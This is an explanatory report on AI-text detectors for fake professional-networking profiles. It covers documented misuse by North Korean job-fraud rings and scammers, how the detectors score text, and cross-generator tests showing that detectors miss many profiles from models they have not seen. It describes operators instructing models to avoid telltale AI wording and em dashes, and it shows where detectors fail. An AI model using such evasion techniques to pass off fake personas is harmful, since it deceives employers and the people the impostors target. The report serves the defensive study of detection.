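# Do AI-text detectors trained on one language model catch fake professional profiles written by another?

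## What is an AI-written profile, and how do text detectors work?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, wrote a given passage. Vendors mostly promote detectors for catching plagiarism and exam cheating, but professional networking sites such as LinkedIn could also use them. Members of these sites publish profiles that summarize their careers, and strangers rely on those profiles when deciding whom to hire, reply to or trust with information.

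Swindlers and spies build profiles for people who do not exist. In mid-2026 the security services of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly warned that Chinese military intelligence uses networking and job sites to approach people with access to classified information, according to *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), a notice from Canada's security service, CSIS. The spies pose as staff of private businesses or think tanks, as Associated Press' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) reported. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone running such a scheme has been able to use a language model to write the text. The model that wrote a text is called its generator, and a platform does not know which generator the next impostor will use.

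### The profile as a document

*The Looming Threat of Fake and LLM-generated LinkedIn Profiles* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2023) divides a LinkedIn profile into fourteen sections, most of them with smaller fields inside. An entry under Experience, for example, has a workplace, a role, a duration, a location and a description. Among the LinkedIn users in its dataset, 98.6% had filled in Experience, 94.6% Education, 86.2% Skills and 78.0% the free-text About section. Only 8% listed projects, and 1% gave test scores. A detector therefore works mostly with names, dates, job titles and lists, plus a few short stretches of prose. This makes detection harder, because detectors tend to do worse on short texts, according to a review of the field, *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025).

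Hand-made fakes, which people assemble without a language model, often show signs of shortcuts. Ayoobi and colleagues found pairs of fake profiles with the same About text, job title and employer, alongside an unprofessional photo. Earlier research they cite found that spammers' profiles were simpler and less detailed than real ones.

With a language model, making another detailed profile takes only another round of prompts. To produce 1,200 artificial profiles, the three researchers first drew the number of entries for each section from the real and fake profiles they had collected. They then gave ChatGPT an instruction for each section. For Experience, they asked for three jobs, each with a title, a company, start and end dates, a city and a brief description of the work.

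### Documented cases

Most public evidence of real use comes from the companies that run the models, since they can read what the operators typed. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) described dozens of accounts that the company had banned. Their users had OpenAI's models write résumés, online job profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants, often tailored to a particular vacancy. They also created "support" personas who could act as references for the applicants. OpenAI traced some of the content to LinkedIn. The behaviour matched public descriptions of North Korean schemes to place IT workers in Western companies, though OpenAI could not establish who or where the users were. In a second OpenAI case study with the same title, published in June 2025, the operators had moved on to generating résumés automatically from job descriptions, skill templates and persona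 profiles.

Anthropic found the same activity on its own service. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), North Korean operatives used Claude to write professional backgrounds, project histories and coherent career narratives. Inventing the persona was a small part of the work, and about 80% of their Claude use looked like the daily tasks of people who already had the job. In one of the simulated prompts that Anthropic published to illustrate the activity, the user asks for a career summary in simple English, without "AI terms and verbs", so the operators were already trying to avoid the style that marks text as AI-written. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar habit among propagandists, some of whom told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes.

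The practice extends beyond job fraud. OpenAI also disrupted a scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, whose members used OpenAI's models to write detailed biographies for fake investment experts and for the staff of trading firms that did not exist. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a North Korean group, which the company calls Jasper Sleet, using unnamed AI tools to list culturally plausible names and extract the required skills from job postings.

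Each AI company behind these reports sees only the misuse of its own models, and no company has logs from people who run downloaded models on private computers. None of the reports gives a model version for the personas, either, so researchers cannot reproduce the exact text that the fraudsters posted. The reports do show that people misuse a variety of models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly banning people who appeared to use several AI models, and by February 2026 OpenAI was describing a Chinese influence operation that ran Chinese models on its own machines.

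### Fake, or AI-written?

A platform that screens profiles may want to know whether an account is fake, but a text detector may estimate whether a model wrote the text. The answers differ often enough to cause problems.

Ayoobi and colleagues define a fake profile as one that misrepresents its owner or contains fraudulent information, so a fake profile need not be written by a language model. GitLab, a company that hosts software code, found records of a North Korean team that controlled 135 invented identities in September 2024. The team used an AI face-swapping service for the photographs, forged the passports and ran accounts on professional networking sites with automated scripts. It passed just over 40% of its identity checks. GitLab does not mention AI-written profile text. If people wrote the profiles, even a perfect AI-text detector would not have flagged them.

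Some deceptive accounts begin as genuine ones. TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026) describes scammers who take over dormant accounts with a verification badge and rewrite the work history. A group of accounts falsely listed a Colorado recruiting firm as their employer, and one of them belonged to a dentist in Chile.

A profile can also describe a real person but contain AI-polished text, as when someone has a chatbot tidy their About section. Whether that counts as AI-written depends on the definition. Among the definitions Geng and Poibeau collected, one covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes the polished profile, while another covers only text that a model generates. A detector cannot settle the question because the definitions differ on how the text was produced, and the detector receives only the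 text.

What a detector learns to distinguish depends on the labels in its training data. In the Houston dataset, the legitimate profiles came from real members, and the researchers collected them between June 2022 and February 2023, when few members can have used ChatGPT to write their profiles. The researchers labeled all the ChatGPT profiles as fake. Because "AI-written" and "fake" coincide almost perfectly in data like these, a detector trained on them cannot distinguish an impostor from an honest person who used a chatbot. Ayoobi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave that distinction to future research.

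### How a detector reaches a score

Detectors come in several kinds, and two of them matter most here. A supervised detector is a classifier that learns from texts labelled by origin, such as genuine or fake, human or AI. The Houston system is a typical example. The researchers began with labelled profiles and cleaned the text: they put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and very common words, and reduced each remaining word to its dictionary form. (A detector built this way pays no attention to em dashes, since the cleaning removes them from every profile.)

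Next they turned each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. Older embeddings, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed list. Newer ones, such as BERT, adjust the list to the neighbouring words, so "lead" gets different numbers in "lead engineer" and "lead pipe". The researchers also subtracted the embeddings of the section and field names. This reduces the part of a word's meaning that every profile shares, such as the part of "university" that is expected under Education. They then averaged the results into one list of numbers for the whole profile.

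A classifier then converts that list into a score. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the score is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the profile's list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the profiles labelled fake score near 1 and the genuine ones near 0. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every profile that scores above it.

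This procedure gives the classifier no information about why the two groups differ. If one generator overuses a certain verb, the weights may come to depend on that verb, and text from a generator that doesn't overuse it would then score below the threshold.

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It scores how predictable a text is to a reference model, an ordinary language model that the operator can run and that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, and its fourth root is about 0.63. The inverse, about 1.6, is the phrase's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each word. A less predictable phrase with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.2 has a perplexity of about 8.4. Language models tend to generate probable words, so these detectors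 treat low perplexity as evidence of machine writing.

Perplexity alone is a crude signal because people also write predictable sentences. Well-known zero-shot detectors refine it. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and measures how far their probability falls below the original's, on the theory that a model's own wording sits near a local peak in probability. Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other.

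This method seems poorly suited to profiles. "Experienced manager with a proven track record" is predictable whether a person or a model writes it, while an invented employer in an invented town is improbable even when a model made it up. The choice of reference model also matters, because the score depends on how closely the generator's writing resembles that model's.

### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error. The false accept rate is the share of fake (or AI-written) texts that it passes as genuine. The false reject rate is the share of genuine texts that it flags. Much of the literature calls a false reject a "false positive". An accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. Geng and Poibeau point out that 85% accuracy means 15% errors, without showing which kind.

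The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the measures work. The detector has trained on fakes from generator A but none from generator B, and the operator has set the threshold at 50.

| Profiles | Scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 60, 30, 20, 10, 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Fakes from generator A | 95, 90, 80, 70, 40 | 4 of 5 |
| Fakes from generator B | 58, 45, 40, 25, 15 | 1 of 5 |

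On generator A, the detector misses one fake in five, a false accept rate of 20%, and flags one honest person in five, a false reject rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold can catch more fakes but can also flag more honest people. At a threshold of 35, the detector catches all of A's fakes but flags one honest person. At 65, it flags no honest people but misses one fake.

AUROC measures how well the scores separate fakes from genuine texts, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Five fakes from A and five genuine profiles make 25 pairs, and the fake scores higher in 24 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96.

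This comparison of A with B is a cross-generator test, which trains a detector on one model's text and tests it on text from another, the unseen generator (here B). In the example, the AUROC falls to 17 pairs out of 25, or 0.68. Performance at the threshold suffers more, with the false accept rate rising from 20% to 80%. The false reject rate stays at 20% because the genuine profiles have not changed, so a platform that tracked only complaints from honest users would not notice the problem. To catch four of B's five fakes, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 22, which would flag two in five honest people.

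Real detectors show drops of this kind. Geng and Poibeau cite a benchmark in which Binoculars reached an AUROC of at least 0.88 on text from several models but only 0.55, barely above guessing, on text from Claude. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector, so a detector's performance can still depend on which model wrote the text even when it uses no training examples.

A careful cross-generator test changes only the generator. If B's profiles also came from a longer prompt, or described nurses while A's described programmers, the drop in score could have more than one cause. Any systematic difference between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts it is used on is a distribution shift, and a new generator is only one source of it.

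### Why platforms want to decide at sign-up

Many older methods for finding fake accounts rely on behaviour, such as how often an account posts, whom it contacts and how those people respond. This evidence takes time to build up, and the account can do harm in the meantime. Each accepted connection makes the impostor look more credible to the next person and may reveal details that members show only to their contacts. The North Korean team that GitLab exposed used its accounts largely to make connections and send cold messages, and had more than 73,000 leads in its database.

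Registration-time screening avoids the delay by judging an account from what is known at sign-up. Ayoobi and colleagues therefore kept the profile text and left out follower counts, connections, recommendations and activity. LinkedIn already stops many fake accounts at this stage. By its own count, reported by TechSpot, it caught almost 90 million between July and December 2025 before any member could see them. At that scale, even a small false reject rate could turn away many honest people, depending on how common fakes are among sign-ups. A platform can also consider the wording alongside checks that don't use the text.

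A detector that runs at registration also has the least evidence to work with. The Houston profiles were existing accounts rather than new registrations. The researchers had removed the network data, but most profiles had a full work history. An impostor who signs up with a name and one job title, then pastes in the rest a month later, would give a text detector almost nothing to score at sign-up.

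## Can a detector that has never seen AI-written profiles recognise them?

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a platform that wanted to screen for AI-written profiles had hand-made fakes to train a detector on, but almost no AI-written ones. Ayoobi and colleagues at the University of Houston asked whether a detector trained on the hand-made fakes would also catch the AI-written ones. Theirs appears to be the first such test on professional profiles. An earlier experiment tested people rather than detectors. According to Siebel School's *People Are Bad at Spotting Fake LinkedIn Profiles Generated by AI* (2022), Jaron Mink of the University of Illinois and colleagues showed 286 participants three LinkedIn profiles each, two of which contained either a computer-generated photo or computer-generated text.

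### The 3,600 profiles

The Houston dataset has 1,800 legitimate profiles, 600 hand-made fakes and 1,200 profiles written by ChatGPT. Earlier researchers had far less data. Adikari and Dutta (2020), in *Identifying Fake Profiles in LinkedIn*, used 40 legitimate profiles and 34 fakes, the only ones they could find on blogs and websites that had exposed fake profiles.

To find hand-made fakes, the Houston researchers searched LinkedIn for hashtags such as #fake_accounts and #scammers, which led them to posts complaining about particular accounts. Some members who received many connection requests from fakes reported profiles directly to the researchers. Other fakes came from organizations that had invented employees to look bigger. The researchers found these by searching Bing for a company's name and a job title. They then reviewed the accounts by hand.

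All the fakes collected in these ways had either been noticed already or come in batches. A careful impostor's single convincing profile is unlikely to be in the dataset, so the 600 fakes are probably easier to catch than the average fake on LinkedIn. The researchers do not explain how they chose the 1,800 legitimate members.

The researchers generated the ChatGPT profiles with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They must have done so within about three months of ChatGPT's release, since they finished collecting data in February 2023. In their published prompt, they asked only for plausible content. They gave the model no real profile to imitate and did not tell it to avoid sounding like a chatbot, although fraudsters soon began to give such instructions. The experiments therefore measure how well a detector catches ChatGPT profiles when nobody is trying to hide that ChatGPT wrote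 them.

*Ensemble techniques for detecting profile cloning attacks in online social networks* (Mohiuddin and Almogren, 2025) wrongly treats 600 of the ChatGPT profiles as the work of authentic users who had a language model write their content. The dataset's creators generated all 1,200 themselves with ChatGPT. The two halves probably differ in whether the creators copied the number of entries in each section from legitimate profiles or from hand-made fakes.

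### Subtracting the labels

The detector uses a method called section and subsection tag embeddings, or SSTE. It works on one field at a time, such as the role in a job entry. It averages the embeddings of the words in the field, and then subtracts the average of the embeddings of two labels, the section's name ("experiences") and the field's name ("role"). For a field with s words, the formula is

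F = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₛ) / s − (S + T) / 2

where E₁ to Eₛ are the embeddings of the words, S is the embedding of the section's name and T that of the field's name. The average of F over all the fields is the list of numbers that goes to the classifier.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose that a profile has only two fields filled in:

| Field | Average of the words | Average of the two labels | Difference (F) |
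|---|---|---|---|
| Role: "senior engineer" | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Institute: "Lakeside College" | (2, 6) | (2, 5) | (0, 1) |

The average of the two differences is (0.5, 0.5). If logistic regression has learned the weights (4, −2) and a constant of 0, it computes 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The score is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the profile.

The subtraction is meant to remove meaning that all profiles share, but it also seems to add information about a profile's structure to the information about its wording. Any two profiles with the same fields filled in have the same numbers subtracted, here (2, 3.5), and logistic regression can cancel a uniform shift by adjusting its constant. The subtraction therefore affects this kind of classifier only when profiles differ in which fields they fill in or in how many entries they have.

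That should help against hand-made fakes, since earlier research found that spammers' profiles were sparser than real ones. It should help less against the ChatGPT profiles, because the researchers based the number of entries in some of them on real members' profiles.

### Results on hand-made fakes

The researchers first trained the method on 420 legitimate profiles and 420 hand-made fakes, then tested it on 180 new profiles of each type. They repeated this with four embeddings (GloVe, Flair, BERT and RoBERTa) and five classifiers, and averaged the results over the classifiers. Accuracy was between 94.2% and 96.3%, depending on the embedding, which means 13 to 21 mistakes in 360 profiles.

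For comparison, the researchers built a detector from the features Adikari and Dutta had used, which are mostly counts, such as the number of jobs and skills listed. They again left out connections and recommendations. This detector reached 81.8%, about 14.5 percentage points below the best version of the new method. The paper's figure of 17.79% is the relative improvement.

Most of the advantage came from using the text. With no labels subtracted, the same embeddings reached 90.9% to 95.6%, and the full method added only one to three points. For all four embeddings, subtracting only the section names gave worse results than subtracting nothing.

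Duplicates among the hand-made fakes may have inflated these scores. If one copy was in the training set and another in the test set, the detector could recognise the test profile by matching it to the copy, and the researchers mention no step to prevent this. A detector trained only on hand-made fakes would not have had this advantage on the ChatGPT profiles.

### Results on ChatGPT profiles

In the central experiment, the researchers trained the detector on 600 legitimate profiles and 600 hand-made fakes, then tested it on 1,200 other legitimate profiles and all 1,200 from ChatGPT. Accuracy fell to between 71.4% and 76.1%. The researchers considered this important because the detector could spot some of ChatGPT's profiles without having trained on any.

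The paper does not report how many of the ChatGPT profiles got through, but the accuracy and one other published figure are enough for an approximate answer. Let c be the share of ChatGPT profiles that the detector caught and r its false reject rate. The test set had equal numbers of legitimate and ChatGPT profiles, so the accuracy A is (c + 1 − r)/2. The paper also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were correct. With equal numbers of each, F1 = 2c/(1 + c + r). Solving the two equations gives

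c = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

For RoBERTa, A is 0.7612 and F1 is 0.701, so c = 0.701 × 0.2388 / 0.299, or about 0.56. The detector caught about 56% of the ChatGPT profiles and passed roughly 530 of the 1,200 as genuine. Putting c back into the accuracy formula gives a false reject rate of about 4%, or about 45 of the 1,200 legitimate profiles.

The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation for each embedding:

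| Embedding | Accuracy, hand-made fakes | Accuracy, ChatGPT profiles | F1, ChatGPT profiles | ChatGPT profiles missed | Legitimate profiles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 94.8% | 71.4% | 0.630 | about 51% | about 6% |
| Flair | 94.2% | 75.9% | 0.699 | about 44% | about 4% |
| BERT | 96.3% | 72.3% | 0.632 | about 52% | about 3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 76.1% | 0.701 | about 44% | about 4% |

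These miss rates are approximate because the published figures are averages over five classifiers, and the formula is exact only for a single classifier. The calculation also assumes that F1 refers to the fake class. If it referred to the legitimate class, the two error rates would swap, and the detector would have flagged about half of all legitimate members while missing few fakes. That is unlikely, because *Weak Links in LinkedIn* (Gulati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained without AI-written profiles wrongly accepted 42–52% of them.

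Roughly half of the ChatGPT profiles would therefore have got past the detector, compared with about one in 20 of the hand-made fakes. The second figure is based on the earlier test, where F1 and accuracy were nearly equal, which happens when the errors fall about evenly on fake and honest profiles. Some of what the detector had learned still carried over to the ChatGPT profiles. A coin toss would also miss half of them, but it would flag half of the honest members too, and the detector flagged only 3–6% of those members.

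It is unclear what the detector learned in training that helped it recognise ChatGPT's profiles. Some of those profiles copied their number of entries from hand-made fakes and may have been easier to catch, but the paper does not give separate results for them. If they were easier, part of the detector's success came from the researchers' sampling and not from any trait of ChatGPT's writing. There is some evidence that these profiles differ noticeably from the other ChatGPT profiles. A classifier that Mohiuddin and Almogren trained to separate the two groups correctly identified 97% of one and 93% of the other, although the same model had written both.

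Choosing a detector by its score on known fakes can also be a mistake. BERT was the best of the four embeddings on hand-made fakes but missed the largest share of the ChatGPT profiles, while Flair was the worst on hand-made fakes and tied for the best on the ChatGPT ones. The differences on hand-made fakes amount to a few profiles and could be chance, but a platform with only those fakes to test on would have had no reason to prefer Flair.

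### Training on ChatGPT profiles alone

Hand-made fakes were the hardest part of the dataset to find, while anyone can generate ChatGPT profiles in quantity. The researchers therefore ran the reverse experiment to see whether ChatGPT fakes could replace hand-made ones in training. They trained the detector on 1,200 ChatGPT profiles and 1,200 legitimate ones, and tested it on 600 hand-made fakes and 600 legitimate profiles.

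Accuracy averaged 63.1% across the four embeddings, ranging from 57.3% for Flair to 69.5% for GloVe. The researchers described this as reasonable performance and a promising starting point. The F1 scores, between 0.255 and 0.564, are much less encouraging. By the same calculation as before, the detectors missed between 61% and 85% of the hand-made fakes and flagged fewer than 1% of the legitimate profiles. A program that approved every profile would have scored 50% accuracy on this test, about seven points below Flair.

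The detectors seem to have learned what ChatGPT's profiles have in common, which is of little help in judging whether a profile is fraudulent. Adikari and Dutta anticipated this problem and insisted on using real-world fakes. They warned that simulated fakes may exaggerate the traits researchers expect and leave out traits that real fakes have.

GloVe had the lowest accuracy when the detector was trained on hand-made fakes and tested on ChatGPT profiles, but the highest in the reverse direction. The other three embeddings take neighbouring words into account, so they may capture more of ChatGPT's phrasing, which helps a detector find ChatGPT profiles but not other fakes. This is only a guess, but the results of the next experiment fit it.

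### Adding 20 examples

The researchers then added ChatGPT profiles, from one up to 600, to the training data of the detector trained on hand-made fakes. They added an equal number of legitimate profiles each time and tested on the profiles they had left out. With Flair, BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy reached roughly 90% after only about 20 ChatGPT profiles. GloVe needed many more to reach similar accuracy.

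This is a large gain from very little data, since 20 profiles made up less than 2% of the training set. The paper reports only accuracy for this experiment, so it is uncertain how many fakes the detector missed. If the false reject rate stayed between 3% and 6%, an accuracy of 90% would mean the detector still missed 14–17% of the ChatGPT profiles, down from about half.

Twenty examples were probably enough for the classifier to learn to recognise the rest because the ChatGPT profiles were so alike. They came from one model and one set of prompts over a short period. The prompts may also have left traces. For instance, the published prompt asked for a description of every job, which real members can leave out.

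The researchers also tested which sections the retrained detector relied on by removing them one at a time. Only removing the Experience section made a notable difference. Removing the About section, which usually has the most free prose, barely mattered. They left finding out what in the Experience section gives fakes away to future work. Relying on this section is a practical weakness at sign-up, when the work history may still be blank.

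Training on more ChatGPT profiles helps further. Mohiuddin and Almogren reached 96.1% accuracy on the same 3,600 profiles and presented this as a clear improvement on the 76.1% that Ayoobi and colleagues had reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 76.1% came from a detector that had trained on no ChatGPT profiles, while the newer system trained on about 970 of them and sorted profiles into four groups instead of two.

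They also object that the Houston team lost useful evidence by lowercasing all text and deleting very common words like "of" and "the", since capitalization and such words can reveal a writer's style. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because both the training data and the text cleaning changed.

### The claim about "various LLMs"

In Ayoobi and colleagues' experiment, about 20 examples of a model's profiles were enough for the retrained detector to catch most of the other profiles that the same model wrote from the same kind of prompt. The 20 added profiles and the profiles in the test set came from the same model, so the retrained detector was never tested on an unseen generator. Their experiments therefore do not test their broader conclusion that, as language models multiply, the method "can still detect fake profiles created by various LLMs accurately".

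The claim would be easier to defend if it described a procedure: the platform generates about 20 profiles with each new model and retrains the detector. That would cost very little. But the platform would have to cover every model that impostors might use, including modified ones run on their own computers, and guess how they prompt them. It would also need to know that adding examples from a tenth model does not make the detector worse at recognising profiles from the first. The researchers did not test any of this.

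The 71–76% result comes from a detector whose training fakes were all made by hand, so it shows how well that training carries over to ChatGPT's profiles. It cannot show whether a detector trained on ChatGPT's profiles would catch Claude's or Gemini's. A cross-generator test needs profiles from at least two models, and the Houston dataset had profiles from only one until Gulati and colleagues added 600 from GPT-4.

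## Does training on one model's profiles catch another model's?

Gulati and colleagues generated the 600 new profiles with GPT-4 Turbo, a later and more capable OpenAI model than GPT-3.5. They then trained detectors on one model's profiles and tested them on the other's. Training on GPT-3.5 profiles carried over partly to GPT-4 profiles. A detector that used all the available features gained almost nothing from training on GPT-4 profiles when tested on GPT-3.5 profiles.

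### The GPT-4 profiles

Unlike the Houston researchers, Gulati and colleagues included selected genuine profiles in the prompt as examples (few-shot prompting). They also varied the profiles by region, industry, role and type of organization, according to the *Datasets* page of the project's website.

To check how realistic the AI-written profiles were, the team measured their cosine similarity to genuine ones, or how closely the profiles' embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 88.9% and ranged from 64.2% to 99.4%. The paper doesn't report the similarity between pairs of genuine profiles, so it's hard to tell whether 88.9% is high. Two strangers' profiles may be nearly as similar, since both contain job titles, employers and degrees.

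The researchers set aside 30% of each kind of profile for testing and built four training sets from the rest:

| Training set | Genuine | Hand-made fakes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI profiles | 1,260 | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| With GPT-3.5 | 1,260 | 420 | 840 | 0 |
| With GPT-4 | 1,260 | 420 | 0 | 420 |
| With both | 1,260 | 420 | 840 | 420 |

Every test set contained the same 540 genuine profiles and 180 hand-made fakes. Each also included 360 GPT-3.5 profiles, 180 GPT-4 profiles, or both.

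### 167 numbers per profile

The detectors turned each profile into 167 numbers, of which 150 came from the text. The team embedded each section as one block, subtracted the embedding of the section's name, and averaged the results. This is a coarser version of the Houston method, which also subtracted the embeddings of the field names within each section. The team then used principal component analysis to reduce the average to 150 numbers, which kept 93.6–98.9% of the variation, depending on the embedding used.

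The other 17 numbers describe the profile's structure. They include the number of jobs, education entries, skills, recommendations, followers and connections. *Implementation details*, another page on the project's website, also lists the average length of a job.

The researchers kept two of six classifiers, XGBoost and CatBoost. Both build a long series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no checks to the 167 numbers, such as whether the profile lists more than 12 skills, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tuned the classifiers' settings on genuine profiles and hand-made fakes, without any AI-written profiles, which makes the tests on AI-written profiles fairer.

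### What carried over

Detectors trained without AI profiles wrongly accepted 6–7% of the hand-made fakes. When the test included AI-written profiles, the false accept rate rose to 42–52%. The worst result came from DeBERTa embeddings combined with CatBoost.

The table gives the false accept rates for detectors that used all 167 numbers. An asterisk marks cases where the paper has a figure for only one detector, Flair with XGBoost.

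| Training set | Tested with GPT-3.5 fakes | Tested with GPT-4 fakes | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI profiles | 38.5%* | not given | up to 52.1% |
| With GPT-3.5 | as low as 1.3% | 16.9–19.3% | not given |
| With GPT-4 | 36.1%* | about 2% | not given |
| With both | 1.3–2.6% | 1.3–2.6% | 1.3–2.6% |

Training on GPT-3.5 profiles seems to have helped detectors catch GPT-4 profiles, since detectors trained without any AI profiles missed about half of the fakes in the combined test. But the detectors trained on GPT-3.5 profiles still missed many more fakes from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5.

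Training on GPT-4 profiles barely helped Flair with XGBoost detect GPT-3.5 profiles. A platform that replaced its old training fakes with ones from the latest model could therefore have missed fakes written with the older model. The training set had twice as many GPT-3.5 profiles as GPT-4 profiles, which may partly explain why training on GPT-3.5 and testing on GPT-4 gave different results from the reverse.

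After retraining on profiles from both models, the detectors missed only 1.3–2.6% of fake profiles from either one and wrongly rejected 1.5–2.4% of the genuine profiles (8 to 13 of 540). The experiment doesn't show how many profiles from a third model would get through, because the detectors had trained on both of the models tested.

### The rates probably understate the misses

The published false accept rates seem to count hand-made fakes together with AI-written ones. The 38.52% rate for Flair with XGBoost matches 208 misses out of 540 fakes, the total of 360 GPT-3.5 profiles and 180 hand-made ones. Another published rate, 2.59%, matches 14 misses out of 540. No whole number of misses out of 360 gives either rate.

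These detectors missed only 6–7% of the hand-made fakes, so the pooled rate makes them look better at catching AI-written profiles than they were. If 12 of the fakes that Flair with XGBoost missed were hand-made, the other 196 were GPT-3.5 profiles, about 54% of the 360. After training on GPT-4 profiles, it missed 195 fakes in total. If 12 of those were again hand-made, it still missed about 51% of the GPT-3.5 profiles.

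The same adjustment changes the other results, but these estimates are less certain because the published figures don't all convert to whole numbers of profiles. DeBERTa with CatBoost would have missed about two-thirds of the AI-written profiles in the combined test. The detectors trained on GPT-3.5 would have missed roughly 27–32% of the GPT-4 profiles, rather than 17–19%.

### Counts against wording

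To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained separate detectors on the 150 text numbers and on the 17 counts. These are the F1 scores from before they added any AI-written profiles to the training data:

| Features | Hand-made fakes only | With GPT-3.5 | With GPT-4 | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 95.2–96.2% | 67.1–77.2% | 75.2–81.4% | 57.5–71.6% |
| Counts only | 95.0–95.6% | 78.7–80.6% | 78.7–80.6% | 78.7–80.6% |
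| Text and counts | 96.4–97.1% | not given | not given | 67.9–73.8% |

The 17 counts did about as well as the text on hand-made fakes and generally held up better against AI-written ones. They also beat the full detector on the combined test, so adding the text made it worse. Gulati and colleagues rank the full set of features as the most robust, which their figures support only after retraining. (The columns are hard to compare with one another, because hand-made fakes make up half of the fakes in the GPT-4 test but only a quarter in the combined one.)

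After retraining, detectors transferred better when they used only the text. Text-only detectors trained with GPT-4 profiles had false accept rates of 2.6–8.3% on the GPT-3.5 test, almost the same as their 3.1–8.3% on the GPT-4 test. Flair with XGBoost, which also used the counts, had a rate of 36.1% on the GPT-3.5 test after the same training. Adding the 17 counts seems to have removed nearly all of the detector's ability to transfer. The paper has no text-only result for transfer from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

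The likely reason is that the counts made GPT-4's profiles too easy to recognise. A detector that used only the counts and was trained on GPT-4's profiles reached an F1 score of up to 96.75% on them. The equivalent training on GPT-3.5's profiles raised the F1 score on those profiles only from about 79% to 83–84%.

Suppose GPT-4 listed eight to ten skills for nearly everyone, while genuine members listed anywhere from none to fifty. The trees could then pick out most of GPT-4's profiles by the number of skills, and the classifier would rely little on the wording. GPT-3.5's profiles would pass as genuine, because Ayoobi and colleagues had copied the number of entries in each section from real profiles and hand-made fakes.

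The project's *Feature Insights & Calibration* page instead suggests that the counts still worked before retraining because language models struggle to imitate signals such as skill counts and connection networks. That is a weak explanation for GPT-3.5, since the Houston researchers chose how many entries its profiles had. An impostor can also choose how many skills to list. The paper's own suggestion that the counts capture traces of how each set was generated fits the results better.

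### Followers at sign-up

Three of the counts are a problem for screening at registration, because a new account has no followers, connections or recommendations. Ayoobi and colleagues left them out for this reason. Gulati and colleagues included them, but their paper does not explain where the numbers came from for people who never existed.

If the genuine members in the training data mostly have hundreds of connections, a classifier may treat zero connections as a sign of a fake and reject honest new members, who all start with zero. The false reject rate of 1.5–2.4% comes from established members, so a platform can't assume it would hold at sign-up.

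The researchers did not test the detectors without these three counts, but some evidence suggests the counts mattered. The Houston team's count-based detector, which left out connections and recommendations, had an F1 score of 0.816 on hand-made fakes, compared with 0.95–0.96 for the 17 counts. But the two detectors also used different classifiers and training sets, so the network counts may account for only part of the gap. For sign-up, the text-only results are more relevant, even though the full detectors scored better after training on both models.

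### A warning sign that arrives too late

Gulati and colleagues also looked for a property that would identify robust detectors. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a detector's estimated probability that a profile is fake and the true answer (1 for fake, 0 for real). If a detector gives a fake profile a 10% chance of being fake, the squared gap is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. At 90%, it is 0.01.

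Detectors with lower Brier scores also had lower false accept rates, with a correlation above 0.96 for those that used DeBERTa. The researchers take this as evidence that well-calibrated detectors, whose probabilities match how often they are right, resist AI-written fakes better. But the team probably computed both measures on the same test profiles, and a detector that confidently passes fakes will have a high Brier score on those fakes. The two measures would then rise and fall together whatever the cause.

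The score was not useful for predicting how many fakes a detector would miss. Flair with XGBoost had an excellent score of 0.019 when the team was choosing its classifiers, but it missed more than a third of the fakes in the GPT-3.5 test. A platform would need labelled AI-written profiles to get a score that reflects them, and it could use those same profiles to count the misses directly.

### People and GPT-4 as judges

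The researchers tested 30 people, who might avoid the problem of unseen generators because they need no training examples. Each person labelled 15 profiles, five of each kind, as genuine, hand-made fake or AI-written fake. The participants labelled 31.4% of the AI-written profiles correctly, slightly less than random guessing among the three labels would achieve. They labelled 38.7% of all the fakes as genuine and 46.6% of the genuine profiles as fake.

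People also did little better than chance in a much larger experiment. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions for job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by language models that predate ChatGPT. Accuracy was 50–52%. Telling participants after each answer whether they were right did not help with the professional descriptions, where accuracy was 51.2%. Some of their rules of thumb were backwards. For example, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, though the AI-written descriptions had fewer. A platform therefore can't count on moderators who read only the text to catch what its detector misses.

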